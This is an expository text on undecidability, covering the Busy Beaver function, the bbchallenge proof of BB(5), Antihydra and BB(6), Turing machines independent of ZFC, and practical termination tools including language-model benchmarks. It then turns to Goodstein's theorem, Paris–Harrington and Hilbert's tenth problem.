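Turing's theorem shows that every halting tester fails on some program, but not how large that program has to be. In 1962 Tibor Radó devised a function that helps to measure this. The size of a Turing machine is the number of states in its table of rules. The nth Busy Beaver number, BB(n), is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before halting, if it starts on a blank tape and uses only the symbols 0 and 1. There are only finitely many n-state machines, so BB(n) is a definite whole number. BB(1) is 1 and BB(2) is 6.

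### Why no algorithm computes BB(n)

Anyone who knew BB(n) could determine whether any n-state machine halts by running it for BB(n) steps. A machine still running after that has run longer than every n-state machine that halts, so it will never halt. An upper bound on BB(n) would also suffice. Aaronson points out in *Three announcements* that one could run all the n-state machines for that many steps, and BB(n) would be the length of the longest run that halted.

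A Turing machine that starts on a blank tape can still carry out a computation on any input, because extra states can write the input on the tape first. An algorithm that computed BB(n) for every n would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

BB also outgrows every function that an algorithm can compute. Let f be any such function. For each n, we can build a machine in two parts. The first part writes n on the tape in binary, which takes about 2 log₂ n states if each digit uses two squares. The second part reads n, computes f(n), counts up to it and halts. The second part is the same for every n, so it has a fixed number of states, c. The whole machine has about 2 log₂ n + c states and runs for more than f(n) steps. When n is large enough, the machine has fewer than n states, so BB(n) is greater than f(n).

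### How BB(5) was found

The next values are BB(3) = 21, BB(4) = 107 and BB(5) = 47,176,870. Radó wrote in 1963 that the four-state case seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady published a proof of the value of BB(4) in 1983, and in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the value of BB(5).

Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine in 1989 that halts after 47,176,870 steps. To show that this was the record, someone had to prove that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. In 2022 Tristan Stérin founded the Busy Beaver Challenge, or bbchallenge, an online project to do this. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and some were anonymous. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how they succeeded.

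There are about 16.7 trillion ways to fill in a five-state table, but most of the differences between them don't matter. The proof starts with an empty table and runs the machine until it reaches a missing rule. It then tries every possible choice for that rule and continues each case in the same way, so it never fills in rules that a machine doesn't use. For instance, if the first rule makes the machine move right forever in the same state, one case covers all 794 billion ways of completing the table. Ignoring the names of the states removes more duplicates, and 181,385,789 machines remain.

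The contributors then wrote *deciders*, programs that try to determine whether a machine halts but may answer "unknown". Most of them look for a set of configurations, where a configuration is the machine's state, its position on the tape and the tape's contents. The set must contain the starting configuration and no halting one, and each step from a member of the set must lead to another member. A machine with such a set can never halt. The set may include configurations that the machine never reaches, so it can be much easier to describe than the run itself. Software verification tools use the same idea. Turing's theorem rules out a decider that works on every machine, but the project needed only enough deciders to cover one finite list of machines.

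All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of these machines behaves chaotically for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop.

In spring 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released a complete proof in Coq, a proof checker since renamed Rocq. Coq verified that the deciders never give a wrong answer, generated the list of machines, and ran the deciders on it. Anyone who trusts Coq therefore needs to read only a 121-line file containing the theorem and its definitions. Brady's proof of BB(4) was harder to check, because he examined the last machines by reading long printouts of their runs.

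### BB(6) and Antihydra

BB(6) is unknown, and the machines that set lower bounds for it run too long to simulate one step at a time. Researchers instead prove rules that let them skip huge numbers of steps. By 2022 they had shown that BB(6) is greater than a tower of fifteen 10s, meaning 10 to the power 10 to the power 10 and so on. BB(6) has more digits than the universe has atoms (Quanta Magazine, 2025).

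In June 2025 mxdys broke the record twice in nine days. The second machine still holds it, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page. The number of steps it takes is greater than a tower of 10s whose height is a tower of 10s, whose height is a tower of eight 10s.

To find the exact value, researchers also have to deal with all the machines that seem to run for ever. One six-state machine, which mxdys singled out in June 2024, is called Antihydra. Stripped of the details of its tape, it does this:

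```
h = 8, c = 0
repeat until c = -1:
    if h is even, add 2 to c; if h is odd, subtract 1 from c
    add half of h, rounded down, to h
```

The values of h begin 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60. The machine halts if, at any point, it has produced more than twice as many odd values as even ones.

If the values were odd or even at random, like fair coin flips, c would rise by an average of 1/2 per round. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* reports a simulation of 2³⁸ rounds, about 275 billion, after which c was above 137 billion. Under this coin-flip model, the chance that c would ever fall to −1 from there is less than 1 in 10 to the power of 28 billion.

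But h follows a fixed rule, and nobody has proved that its odd and even values are balanced enough. The rule resembles the one in the famous Collatz conjecture, which halves even numbers and replaces each odd number x with 3x + 1. Antihydra is also closely related to Kurt Mahler's old question about the fractional parts of multiples of powers of 3/2. The coin-flip estimate is good evidence that Antihydra never halts, but Blanchard and colleagues warn that a bad probabilistic model can predict that a machine is certain to halt when it provably runs for ever.

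Proving the value of BB(6) would require showing that Antihydra does not run longer than the record holder and then halt. Nobody knows how to show this. Other machines pose the same kind of obstacle, including one with an estimated 2/5 chance of halting.

AI systems have helped to eliminate many of the other six-state machines, especially among the last thousand or so. By 30 October 2026, mxdys's list of unsolved machines was down to 608, counting equivalent machines once, and still included Antihydra. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6), although they present this as the latest in a tradition of predictions, the earlier ones of which were wrong.

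### Machines that search for a contradiction in ZFC

Larger machines run into a definite limit on what can be proved. Let Z be an n-state machine that searches the theorems of ZFC for a contradiction and halts if it finds one. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that Z runs forever.

Suppose ZFC proved "BB(n) = m" for some number m. ZFC can prove the result of any finite computation, so it could also prove whether Z halts within m steps. If Z halts, ZFC is inconsistent. If it doesn't, ZFC could prove that Z never halts and so prove its own consistency, which again makes it inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, it proves no statement of the form "BB(n) = m".

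ZFC does prove that BB(n) has some value. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* mentions Oscar Cunningham's observation that adding the true value of BB(n) to PA as an axiom would let PA prove that ZFC is consistent.

Yedidia and Aaronson (2016) presented the first explicit machine of this sort in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*. It had 7,910 states and relied on a result of Harvey Friedman's that has no published proof. Proving that the machine runs forever also required an axiom stronger than ZFC. Later that month Stefan O'Rear avoided both problems by searching for contradictions directly, and reduced the state count to 1,919 and then to 748.

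Progress then slowed. Johannes Riebel found a 745-state machine in 2023, Rohan Ridenour reached 636 in 2024, and Andrew J. Wade reached 432 in August 2025. In October 2026 the record fell four times in eleven days, to 335, 254, 230 and 215 states. AI systems helped find or check the last three machines, and all three have proofs in Rocq.

Part of the saving comes from searching the proofs of a theory other than ZFC. Any theory will do if ZFC can prove that it is consistent exactly when ZFC is. The mathematics blogger theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need only one axiom schema, a template that generates infinitely many axioms. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the smallest machine now known, which has 215 states. Its table of rules would fit into about 525 bytes, roughly the length of a 90-word paragraph.

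### A machine for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. Like Goldbach's conjecture, it is equivalent to a never-halts statement. Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine of 5,372 states that tests an elementary inequality for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let L(j) be the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to j, and let D be the product of L(1), L(2) and so on up to L(n − 1). The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n,

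|(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/D) − n²/2| < 6n^(3/2).

When n = 4, for example, D is 1 × 2 × 6 = 12. The sum of the fractions is about 3.1 and n²/2 is 8, so the difference is about 4.9, well below the limit of 48. The inequality depends on the primes because L(j) grows only when j is a prime or a power of a prime. If the primes deviated too far from their expected distribution, the difference would exceed the limit for some n, and the machine would halt.

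On 30 May 2016, Yuri Matiyasevich, O'Rear and Aaronson announced a 744-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. For ten years nobody knew whether it halts. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reported that on 20 November 2026 AI models produced a computer-checked proof of a more general hypothesis. The machine therefore runs for ever. In 1965 James Randels described a machine of fewer than 400 states that would halt only if Fermat's Last Theorem were false. Andrew Wiles's proof of the theorem in 1994 showed that this machine never halts either.

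If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove a value for BB(744), because 744 is above the 215-state bound. Someone could still settle this particular 744-state machine, because finding BB(744) requires an answer for every machine of that size, including one that searches for contradictions in ZFC.

Aaronson pointed out in 2016 that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would make the search for smaller Riemann machines, which halt exactly when the hypothesis is false, trivial. A one-state machine that loops forever would qualify, because the hypothesis would be true and the machine would never halt. The number of states needed to express an open problem can therefore fall to one when someone solves it.

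### Between 6 and 215 states

Many well-known problems correspond to machines smaller than the ones for ZFC. The table combines the records in BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids* with a more recent result.

| States | The smallest known machine halts only if |
|---|---|
| 6 | Antihydra's count reaches −1 |
| 14 | the 3x + 1 rule has a cycle of positive whole numbers other than 4, 2, 1 |
| 14 | some power of 2 above 2⁸ has no digit 2 in base 3 |
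| 21 | Goldbach's conjecture is false |
| 37 | there is an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors |
| 95 | the Riemann hypothesis is false |
| 192 | the set theory New Foundations is inconsistent |
| 215 | ZFC is inconsistent |

Most of these records date from October 2026. The question about powers of 2 is a conjecture of Paul Erdős. *Hardness of busy beaver value BB(15)* (Stérin and Woods, 2021) gave an earlier machine for it, with 15 states. Google DeepMind found the current Goldbach and Riemann machines. An earlier Goldbach machine has 25 states, and its behaviour has been proved in the proof checker Lean.

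The 192-state machine was found with ChatGPT in November 2026, as theHigherGeometer (2026) reported. If New Foundations is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever. ZFC can prove this because it is the stronger theory, so the machine does not lower ZFC's record.

The first n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) lies somewhere in this range. ZFC cannot prove the value for any larger n either, because such a proof would give an upper bound for all the smaller values, and a finite computation would then determine them exactly. The first such n is also the size of the smallest machine that runs forever without a ZFC proof that it does. If ZFC could prove that each non-halting machine of a given size runs forever, those finitely many proofs, together with the runs of the machines that halt, would establish BB for that size.

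Nobody knows where this threshold is. It is at most 215, and it is at least 6 because ZFC can formalise the proof of BB(5)'s value. Aaronson has conjectured that ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(20) and that PA cannot prove the value of BB(10). Whether Antihydra halts could in principle be independent of ZFC, but nobody has shown that it is. The problem's difficulty is weak evidence of independence, since the Riemann hypothesis resisted proof for 167 years. Finding a smaller machine whose halting depends on ZFC's consistency would lower the upper limit, and raising the lower limit to 7 would require a proof of BB(6)'s value.

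## How are undecidable problems solved in practice?

Programmers often need to know whether a program can hang or crash, and the theorems of Turing and Rice show that no algorithm can determine this in every case. But the theorems rule out only a method that accepts every program, always finishes, and always gives a correct yes or no. Practical tools give up one of these requirements. Some can return "don't know", as the deciders in the Busy Beaver project do. Others make errors in one direction only, or reject programs that break certain rules.

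### Three ways to relax the problem

Here is a halting tester that may answer "don't know":

```
define cautious(p, x):
    run p on x for up to 1,000 steps
    if it stopped, return "halts"
    if it returned exactly to an earlier state, return "runs forever"
    otherwise return "don't know"
```

This tester always finishes and is never wrong. Its own `contrary` program loops if the tester returns "halts" and stops otherwise. The tester must return "don't know" for that program, because both other answers would be false. A better tester would return "don't know" less often, but no tester of this kind can eliminate that answer.

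A checker can also make errors on one side only. Suppose it warns about every division unless it can show that the divisor is not zero, and someone gives it this program:

```
read a whole number x
if x * x = x + 1:
    print 1 / 0
```

The checker warns of a possible division by zero, although no whole number satisfies the equation and the program never crashes. It can give false warnings like this one, but it never misses a real division by zero. Ordinary testing finds only real crashes, but it can miss some.

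The remaining option is to restrict the programs. If a language's only loops have the form "repeat n times", with n fixed before the loop starts, every program in it halts. Some questions about behaviour then become decidable. For example, one can find out what a program outputs on input 0 by running it. But no algorithm can tell, for every program in the language, whether it outputs 0 on at least one input. Given any ordinary program p, the language can express a program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and outputs 0 if p has stopped and 1 if it hasn't. This program always halts, and it outputs 0 for some n exactly when p halts.

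The restriction also excludes some useful programs. In any language where every program halts and a computer can recognise the valid programs, the programs that turn one whole number into another can be numbered. The task "run program n on input n and add 1" then always finishes, but no program in the language performs it, because its result differs from program n's result on input n. The language therefore cannot express its own interpreter.

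### Termination provers

To prove that a loop ends, it is enough to find a whole-number quantity that never drops below zero and gets smaller on every pass. This is a *ranking function*. Turing himself recommended the method in a 1949 talk on checking programs. Euclid's procedure for the greatest common divisor of two positive whole numbers is a good example:

```
while a ≠ b:
    if a > b: a = a - b
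    else: b = b - a
```

Starting from 12 and 18, the pair becomes 12 and 6, then 6 and 6. The sum a + b falls from 30 to 18 to 12.

A termination prover can find this sum by algebra. It first proves that a and b stay positive, since the loop always subtracts the smaller number from the larger. It then tries a ranking function of the form pa + qb, with p and q unknown. A pass through the first branch lowers this by pb, and a pass through the second lowers it by qa. Both a and b are at least 1, so any positive whole numbers p and q work, and p = q = 1 gives a + b.

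Without the condition that a and b are positive, the loop could run forever. For example, if a is 5 and b is 0, it keeps subtracting 0 from 5. To prove that a program can run forever, a tool looks for a set of states that the program can enter but never leave, such as the single state in this example.

Some loops need more than one quantity:

```
while x > 0:
    if y > 0: y = y - 1
    else:
        x = x - 1
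        y = a number typed by the user
```

Here y can jump to any value, so neither y nor x + y always falls. But each pass either lowers x, or leaves x unchanged and lowers y from a positive value. The user can prolong the loop but can't make it run forever, because x can fall only finitely many times, and y can fall only finitely many times between one drop in x and the next.

In 2006 Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko presented Terminator, a Microsoft Research tool that applied such reasoning to Windows device drivers, where an endless loop can freeze the whole computer. Terminator built up a list of quantities instead of needing one ranking function for the whole program. Starting with an empty list, it searched for a sequence of steps around a loop that lowered nothing on the list. If it found one, it looked for a quantity that those steps did lower, added it to the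 list, and searched again. If none remained, the program was certain to terminate. The search for new quantities can fail or go on forever, so in practice termination provers run with a time limit and return "don't know" when it runs out.

### Abstract interpretation

Many other questions about a program depend on the values that its variables can take. Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, replaces the exact values with a rough description that covers all of them and perhaps some impossible ones too. The simplest description is an interval. Consider:

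```
x = 0
while x < 10:
    x = x + 1
```

At first x lies in the interval [0, 0]. After one pass it can be 1, so the interval at the top of the loop grows to [0, 1]. Extending it one number at a time could take as long as running the program, so when the upper limit rises, the analyser jumps to [0, ∞). It then goes through the loop once more. Only values below 10 enter, so x lies in [0, 9] inside the loop and in [1, 10] after the addition. Including the starting value gives [0, 10] at the top. The loop ends only when x is at least 10, so x must be 10 afterwards. The analysis would take the same number of steps if the loop's limit were a billion.

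Intervals can also cause false alarms:

```
read a whole number x from 0 to 10
y = x
print 100 / (x - y + 1)
```

The analyser records that x and y both lie in [0, 10]. It computes that x − y lies in [−10, 10] and the divisor in [−9, 11], which includes 0, so it warns of a possible division by zero. In fact x and y are always equal, so the divisor is always 1, but the intervals do not record that equality. An analyser that also tracks differences between variables would avoid this alarm, but it would run more slowly and still raise false alarms on other programs.

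Patrick Cousot's group in Paris developed the analyser Astrée for flight-control software. In 2003 it examined 132,000 lines of C code from the Airbus A340 and proved, with no false alarms, that the code was free of run-time errors such as division by zero and reading past the end of an array. The group achieved this by adding descriptions suited to the program, including some for the digital filters common in control software. Flight code also avoids features that are hard to analyse, such as recursion. The proof covers only these types of error, not whether the software flies the aircraft well.

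### Writing the program and the proof together

Proof assistants such as Rocq, Agda and Lean are also programming languages, and they accept a recursive function for use in proofs only if it visibly terminates. This one passes:

```
define length(list):
    if list is empty: return 0
    else: return 1 + length(list without its first element)
```

Each recursive call works on a shorter list, which the software can recognise from the program text. For Euclid's procedure, the programmer may have to supply the ranking function a + b and a proof that it decreases with each call. Requiring functions to terminate keeps the logic consistent. If the software accepted the definition f(n) = f(n) + 1, a user could subtract f(n) from both sides and prove that 0 = 1.

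The Linux kernel applies a similar rule to eBPF programs, small pieces of code that users can load into the kernel. It rejects any program that its verifier cannot show to be safe and certain to stop, even if the program would have stopped.

Larger systems can be proved correct too. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a proof that seL4, the small core of an operating system, meets its specification. The proof covers about 8,700 lines of C code and took roughly 20 person-years. The team found 144 defects in the C code and made 54 further changes only to make the proof easier. Rice's theorem was no obstacle, because the team had to verify only one program and could rewrite any part that was hard to reason about. The team assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly.

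Xavier Leroy's CompCert is a C compiler with a proof, checked in Rocq, that the compiled program behaves as the original does. No algorithm can determine whether two arbitrary programs are equivalent, but Leroy only had to prove that each transformation in his compiler preserves behaviour. In 2011 researchers at the University of Utah reported that they had tested compilers on random C programs and found bugs in every one, but CompCert's were all in parts that the proof did not cover.

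### How well do the tools perform?

The annual Competition on Software Verification (SV-COMP) tests tools on C programs and allows 15 minutes of processor time per program. In the termination category, a tool gets 2 points for a correct "terminates", 1 for a correct "does not terminate", and 0 for "don't know". It loses 16 points for wrongly claiming that a program does not terminate and 32 for wrongly claiming that one does, so it needs 16 correct "terminates" answers to make up for one mistake of the second kind.

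The 2026 category had 2,146 programs (Beyer and Strejček, 2026, *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*). PROTON won, solving 1,780 of them (83%), followed by UAutomizer with 1,558 (73%) and AProVE with 1,011 (47%). The three tools made only one error in total, when PROTON wrongly reported that a terminating program could run forever.

A "does not terminate" answer counted only if another tool confirmed the evidence for it, and PROTON gave another 162 correct answers that failed this test. "Terminates" answers did not need confirmation, because few checkers could yet handle proofs of termination. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues, 2026) reports that PROTON falls back on "high-confidence" checks when it cannot show that a program runs forever. Its total therefore includes correct answers whether or not PROTON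 proved them.

The best tool also depends on the type of program. On 215 termination tasks from Linux device drivers, SV-COMP (2026) gave UAutomizer 201 of a possible 257 points and PROTON 37. On 32 tasks from uthash, a C library for storing and looking up data, PROTON scored 54 out of 64 and UAutomizer scored 0.

The separate Termination Competition covers several kinds of program, including simple systems that repeatedly rewrite strings of symbols. *termCOMP ’26* (Frohn, 2026) reported its results in July. T2, a successor to Terminator, won the category for programs that manipulate whole numbers. AProVE won on C programs, with help from two other tools, but all the entrants together produced only one new proof in that category. MuVal made 94 errors on C programs after a last-minute update. In the whole-number category, two tools gave conflicting answers and the organisers could not work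 out which was right.

Jörg Endrullis had also submitted 16 rewriting systems to one category as examples that run forever without looping, but the tools proved that one of them terminates and another loops. The tools left most of the others unsolved. Programs that run forever without looping are difficult because they have no repeating pattern for a tool to find.

### Language models

Sultan and colleagues tested whether language models could also determine whether programs terminate. They gave five models 2,328 C programs from SV-COMP 2025, about two-thirds of which terminate. A model that answered "does not terminate" also had to supply a *witness*, a diagram of program states containing a cycle that the program could follow forever. UAutomizer then checked the witness.

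The researchers collected 20 answers per program from each model. In their main test, they drew 10 of these at random, accepted a verdict only if all 10 agreed, and otherwise recorded "unknown". Under SV-COMP's scoring rules, GPT-5 scored 3,520 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3,448. Either would have beaten every dedicated tool except PROTON. CWM, an open model from Meta, scored 3,129, just below UAutomizer. Qwen3-32B scored only 225 when it gave a single answer each time, but 2,895 with the unanimity rule, which removed many heavily penalized mistakes.

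The models were much worse at supplying evidence for their answers. UAutomizer accepted witnesses for only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "does not terminate" answers and 40.7% of Claude's. All of GPT-5's witnesses were well formed, so the format was rarely the problem. Scores also fell as programs got longer, and GPT-5's errors were concentrated in programs that run several threads at once. Both leading models date from 2025, so these results probably understate what current models can do.

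Sultan and colleagues also asked for a simpler form of evidence, the exact condition on the inputs under which a program runs forever. For Euclid's loop above, the condition would be "a and b differ, and at least one of them is zero or negative". Claude gave a correct condition 87% of the time on 40 short programs, and 77% of the time on 40 harder ones whose conditions involved products and squares.

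The SV-COMP programs are public, so the models may have seen them in training. However, renaming functions and variables did not affect performance, which is evidence against simple memorisation. *CWM* (2025) reported an earlier and easier test that used Python translations of termination problems. The models CWM and Qwen3 both answered about 94% correctly at the first attempt.

Even a unanimous vote is not a proof, so these scores would not justify relying on a language model alone for flight software. But a model can suggest a ranking function for a conventional tool to check, an approach Adharsh Kamath and colleagues tried in 2024. A wrong suggestion then wastes some time but cannot produce a false proof.

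### Halting on almost all programs

For one kind of Turing machine, an algorithm can answer the halting problem on almost every program. Joel David Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov proved this in 2006, in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. Their machines have a tape with a left edge and start on the square next to it. As the number of states n grows, the fraction of n-state programs that the algorithm can handle approaches 100%.

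The algorithm runs the program until the machine either falls off the left edge or repeats a state. With n states, this takes at most about n steps. If the machine falls off, the outcome is known, whether that counts as halting or crashing. If it repeats a state first, the algorithm answers "don't know".

"Don't know" becomes rare as the number of states grows, because a machine with randomly chosen rules becomes more likely to fall off the left edge before it repeats a state. As long as the machine keeps entering new states, it uses each rule for the first time, so it is equally likely to move left or right. A random walk of this kind eventually steps off the left edge with probability one, and a machine with more states is likely to walk longer before it repeats one.

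We can conclude little about useful programs from this result, because about half of these machines fall off the left edge of the tape on their first step. The argument fails on a tape without a left edge. Many random programs are also trivial because they contain no instruction to halt. A program with n states besides the halt state has 2n rules, and each leads to the halt state with probability 1/(n + 1). As n grows, the chance that none does approaches 1/e², or about 13.5%.

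*Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) defines a set of whole numbers as "almost decidable" if an algorithm can determine which members of some decidable collection, containing almost all whole numbers, belong to the set. Such a set may still be undecidable. For example, we could number all ordinary programs with perfect squares and let every other number stand for a program that halts immediately. Perfect squares become rarer among larger numbers, so an algorithm could answer the halting question for almost every number. But it would be no better at answering it for the programs people write.

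### Why ordinary programs are easier

Programmers usually write a loop to go through a list, count down or narrow a search, and expect it to end for a reason they could explain. That reason often supplies a short ranking function. Sultan and colleagues suggest that this helps tools on SV-COMP's programs, because many people contributed the programs over the years and few designed them to defeat the tools.

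They also point out that language models still did worse than specialised solvers on some decidable problems, such as finding values that satisfy a large logical formula. Competition organisers generate many of those formulas artificially. Decidability is therefore a poor guide to how hard a problem's typical instances are.

Some very short loops do defeat these methods. The best known is the Collatz loop:

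```
while n > 1:
    if n is even: n = n / 2
    else: n = 3n + 1
```

Starting from 27, n climbs as high as 9,232 and takes 111 steps to reach 1. Mathematicians have tried for decades to settle the conjecture that the loop always ends. If it is true, the number of passes remaining is a ranking function, but using it requires a proof that this number is always finite, which is the original question. Antihydra, the six-state machine that blocks progress on BB(6), poses a similar difficulty.

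In 1972 John Conway considered a family of rules like this one, which multiply n by a fraction that depends on n's remainder after division by some fixed number. He showed that such rules can simulate any computer program, so no algorithm can determine, for every rule and starting number, whether the sequence reaches 1.

A programmer who cannot prove that a loop ends can make it end by adding a counter that starts at a million and falls by one on each pass, and having the program exit the loop when the counter reaches zero. The counter is a ranking function, so any termination prover can prove that the new loop ends. However, the program will sometimes stop a calculation that would have finished with more passes.

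## Which ordinary mathematical questions do the accepted axioms leave open?

The independent statements described so far all concern formal theories or programs, such as the claim that ZFC is consistent. But PA and ZFC also leave open some questions about whole numbers, infinite sets and algebra that do not mention proofs or programs. Mathematicians have answered some of these questions with proofs in stronger theories. They disagree about whether others have answers at all.

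### Goodstein's theorem

In 1944 Reuben Goodstein published a theorem about sequences of whole numbers. To start a sequence, write a number as a sum of powers of 2, then write the exponents in the same way, and so on. For example, 266 is 2⁸ + 2³ + 2, which becomes 2^(2^(2+1)) + 2^(2+1) + 2. Next, replace every 2 with a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way with powers of 3, replace every 3 with a 4, and subtract 1 again. Continue this way until the sequence reaches 0.

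The sequence from 3 is short. In base 2, 3 is 2 + 1. Changing the base to 3 gives 3 + 1, and subtracting 1 leaves 3. This 3 equals the base, so changing the base to 4 turns it into 4, and subtracting 1 leaves 3 again. Since 3 is smaller than the new base, further base changes have no effect, and the sequence falls to 2, 1 and 0.

The Goodstein sequence starting from 4 begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83, 109 and keeps rising until its terms have more than 121 million digits. Kirby and Paris (1982), in *Accessible Independence Results for Peano Arithmetic*, state that it reaches 0 after 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps.

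Goodstein proved that every such sequence reaches 0. His proof uses ordinals, which continue the whole numbers into the infinite. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the whole numbers. It is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and later by ω × 2, ω² and ω^ω. Each term of a Goodstein sequence has a matching ordinal, which one finds by writing ω in place of the base:

| Term | Written in its base | Matching ordinal |
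|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 3² × 2 + 3 × 2 + 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 2 |
| 41 | 4² × 2 + 4 × 2 + 1 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 + 1 |
| 60 | 5² × 2 + 5 × 2 | ω² × 2 + ω × 2 |
| 83 | 6² × 2 + 6 + 5 | ω² × 2 + ω + 5 |

Changing the base does not affect the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it, so the ordinals fall at every step even while the numbers rise. A sequence of ordinals cannot fall forever. For instance, any step down from ω leads to a whole number, and only finitely many steps remain from there. The ordinal is a ranking function like the ones termination provers look for, except that its values can be infinite. The loop with two quantities x and y in the previous section ends for the same reason, with ω × x + y as its ordinal.

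The ordinals in Goodstein's proof all lie below ε₀, the limit of ω, ω^ω, ω^(ω^ω) and so on. Each has a finite expression, so PA can describe and compare them. But PA cannot prove that no sequence of them decreases forever. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1936 that this principle implies that PA is consistent. He assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA and gave a mechanical procedure that turns any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. A contradiction in PA would therefore produce an endless decreasing sequence, which the principle rules out. By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot prove the principle unless PA is inconsistent.

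Kirby and Paris showed that PA cannot prove Goodstein's theorem either. They explain that the sequences are too long, since their lengths eventually outgrow the running time of any program that PA can prove always halts. *Goodstein's theorem revisited* (Rathjen 2014) gives a more elementary proof of this result. Any infinite descending sequence of ordinals that a simple program could generate can be slowed down until it yields a Goodstein sequence that never ends. So Goodstein's theorem implies Gentzen's principle for such programs, and therefore the consistency of PA. Any proof of the theorem must use some principle that goes beyond PA, though it doesn't have to mention ordinals.

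PA can still prove that the sequence ends for any particular starting number, such as 4, because each case is a finite calculation, but it cannot prove the general statement that the sequence ends for every starting number.

According to Rathjen, Goodstein's first draft asserted that his theorem was unprovable in PA. Paul Bernays, who reviewed the draft in 1942, objected that Goodstein's version allowed the base to grow in any way, and PA cannot express a statement about all such sequences. Goodstein removed the assertion, but he could have kept it by restricting the bases to sequences that a simple program can compute. Saul Kripke recalls in *Mathematical Incompleteness Results in First-Order Peano Arithmetic* (2021) that logicians had largely forgotten Goodstein's paper until Kirby and Paris revived it. Logicians have since found similar processes for stronger theories. *Goodstein at the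 Second Threshold* (2026) describes one whose termination is independent of a theory called ID₂.

### From Ramsey's theorem to large cardinals

In any group of six people, there are three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Frank Ramsey proved more generally that, for any number m, every large enough group contains m people who all know each other or m who are all strangers. His theorem also covers more than two kinds of relationship, and relationships among three or more people at a time. Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove this theorem.

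In 1977 Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington numbered the people 1, 2, 3 and so on, and added the condition that the chosen set must have at least as many members as its lowest number. The set {3, 8, 20} qualifies, but {4, 8, 20} does not. The strengthened theorem is still true and has a short proof that uses infinite sets. But PA cannot prove it in full, because the group size it requires grows too quickly.

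ZFC proves both Goodstein's theorem and the Paris–Harrington theorem. Harvey Friedman has spent decades looking for natural statements about whole numbers that are beyond ZFC as well. One of them concerns functions f and g that take several whole numbers and return one. With finitely many exceptions, the output must be between p and q times the largest input, for some fixed p and q greater than 1. Write fA for the set of all outputs that f gives when its inputs come from a set A. Friedman's statement is that for any two such functions there are infinite sets A, B and C of whole numbers with these properties:

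- A and fA have no members in common, nor do C and gB, and everything in A or fA is in C or gB;
- A and fB have no members in common, nor do C and gC, and everything in A or fB is in C or gC.

Friedman's proof assumes that certain *large cardinals* exist, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove there are any. The smallest of the standard ones is an inaccessible cardinal, an uncountable size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining fewer than that many smaller sets. The sets built below an inaccessible cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so its existence implies that ZFC is consistent. Friedman used larger ones, called Mahlo cardinals. He also showed that his statement implies that ZFC is consistent, so some such assumption is unavoidable. Hardly anyone would have had another reason to ask about these sets A, B and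 C, so the example is less natural than Goodstein's.

### Equations with no solutions

In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that would determine whether a given polynomial equation with integer coefficients has an integer solution. For example, x² − 2y² = 1 has the solution x = 3, y = 2, but x² + y² = 3 has none. This problem, the tenth on Hilbert's list, is semidecidable, because a program can try every combination of integers in turn and stop if it finds a solution.

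Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson did much of the work towards an answer, and Yuri Matiyasevich completed it in 1970. They showed how to translate any program p and input x into an equation that has a whole-number solution exactly when p halts on x. An algorithm for Hilbert's problem would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

The problem is decidable for equations with one unknown, because no solution can have an absolute value greater than the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Sun (2026) proved in *Ten Unknowns for Hilbert's Tenth Problem over the Integers* that it is undecidable for equations with ten unknowns, improving on his earlier result for eleven. Whether an equation has solutions in fractions is a separate problem.

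This theorem implies that for every consistent formal theory T that includes basic arithmetic, some equation has no solution but T cannot prove it. The argument is like the one for halting questions. Suppose T could prove, of every equation without solutions, that it has none. Then a program could decide whether any given equation has a solution by searching simultaneously for a solution and for a proof in T that none exists. One search would always succeed, and its answer would be right, because T can verify any solution by arithmetic and so cannot consistently prove that a solvable equation has none. But this problem is undecidable, so no such program exists. By Sun's theorem, ten unknowns are enough for such an equation.

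Translating a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC gives an equation that has a solution exactly when ZFC is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, the equation has no solution, but by Gödel's second theorem ZFC cannot prove this.

### When independence implies truth

If Goldbach's conjecture is false, then some even number is a counterexample, and this can be proved in PA by checking all the pairs of smaller primes, just as it can be proved in PA that a program halts if it does. So if PA cannot refute the conjecture, the conjecture is true. In particular, the conjecture is true if it is independent of PA.

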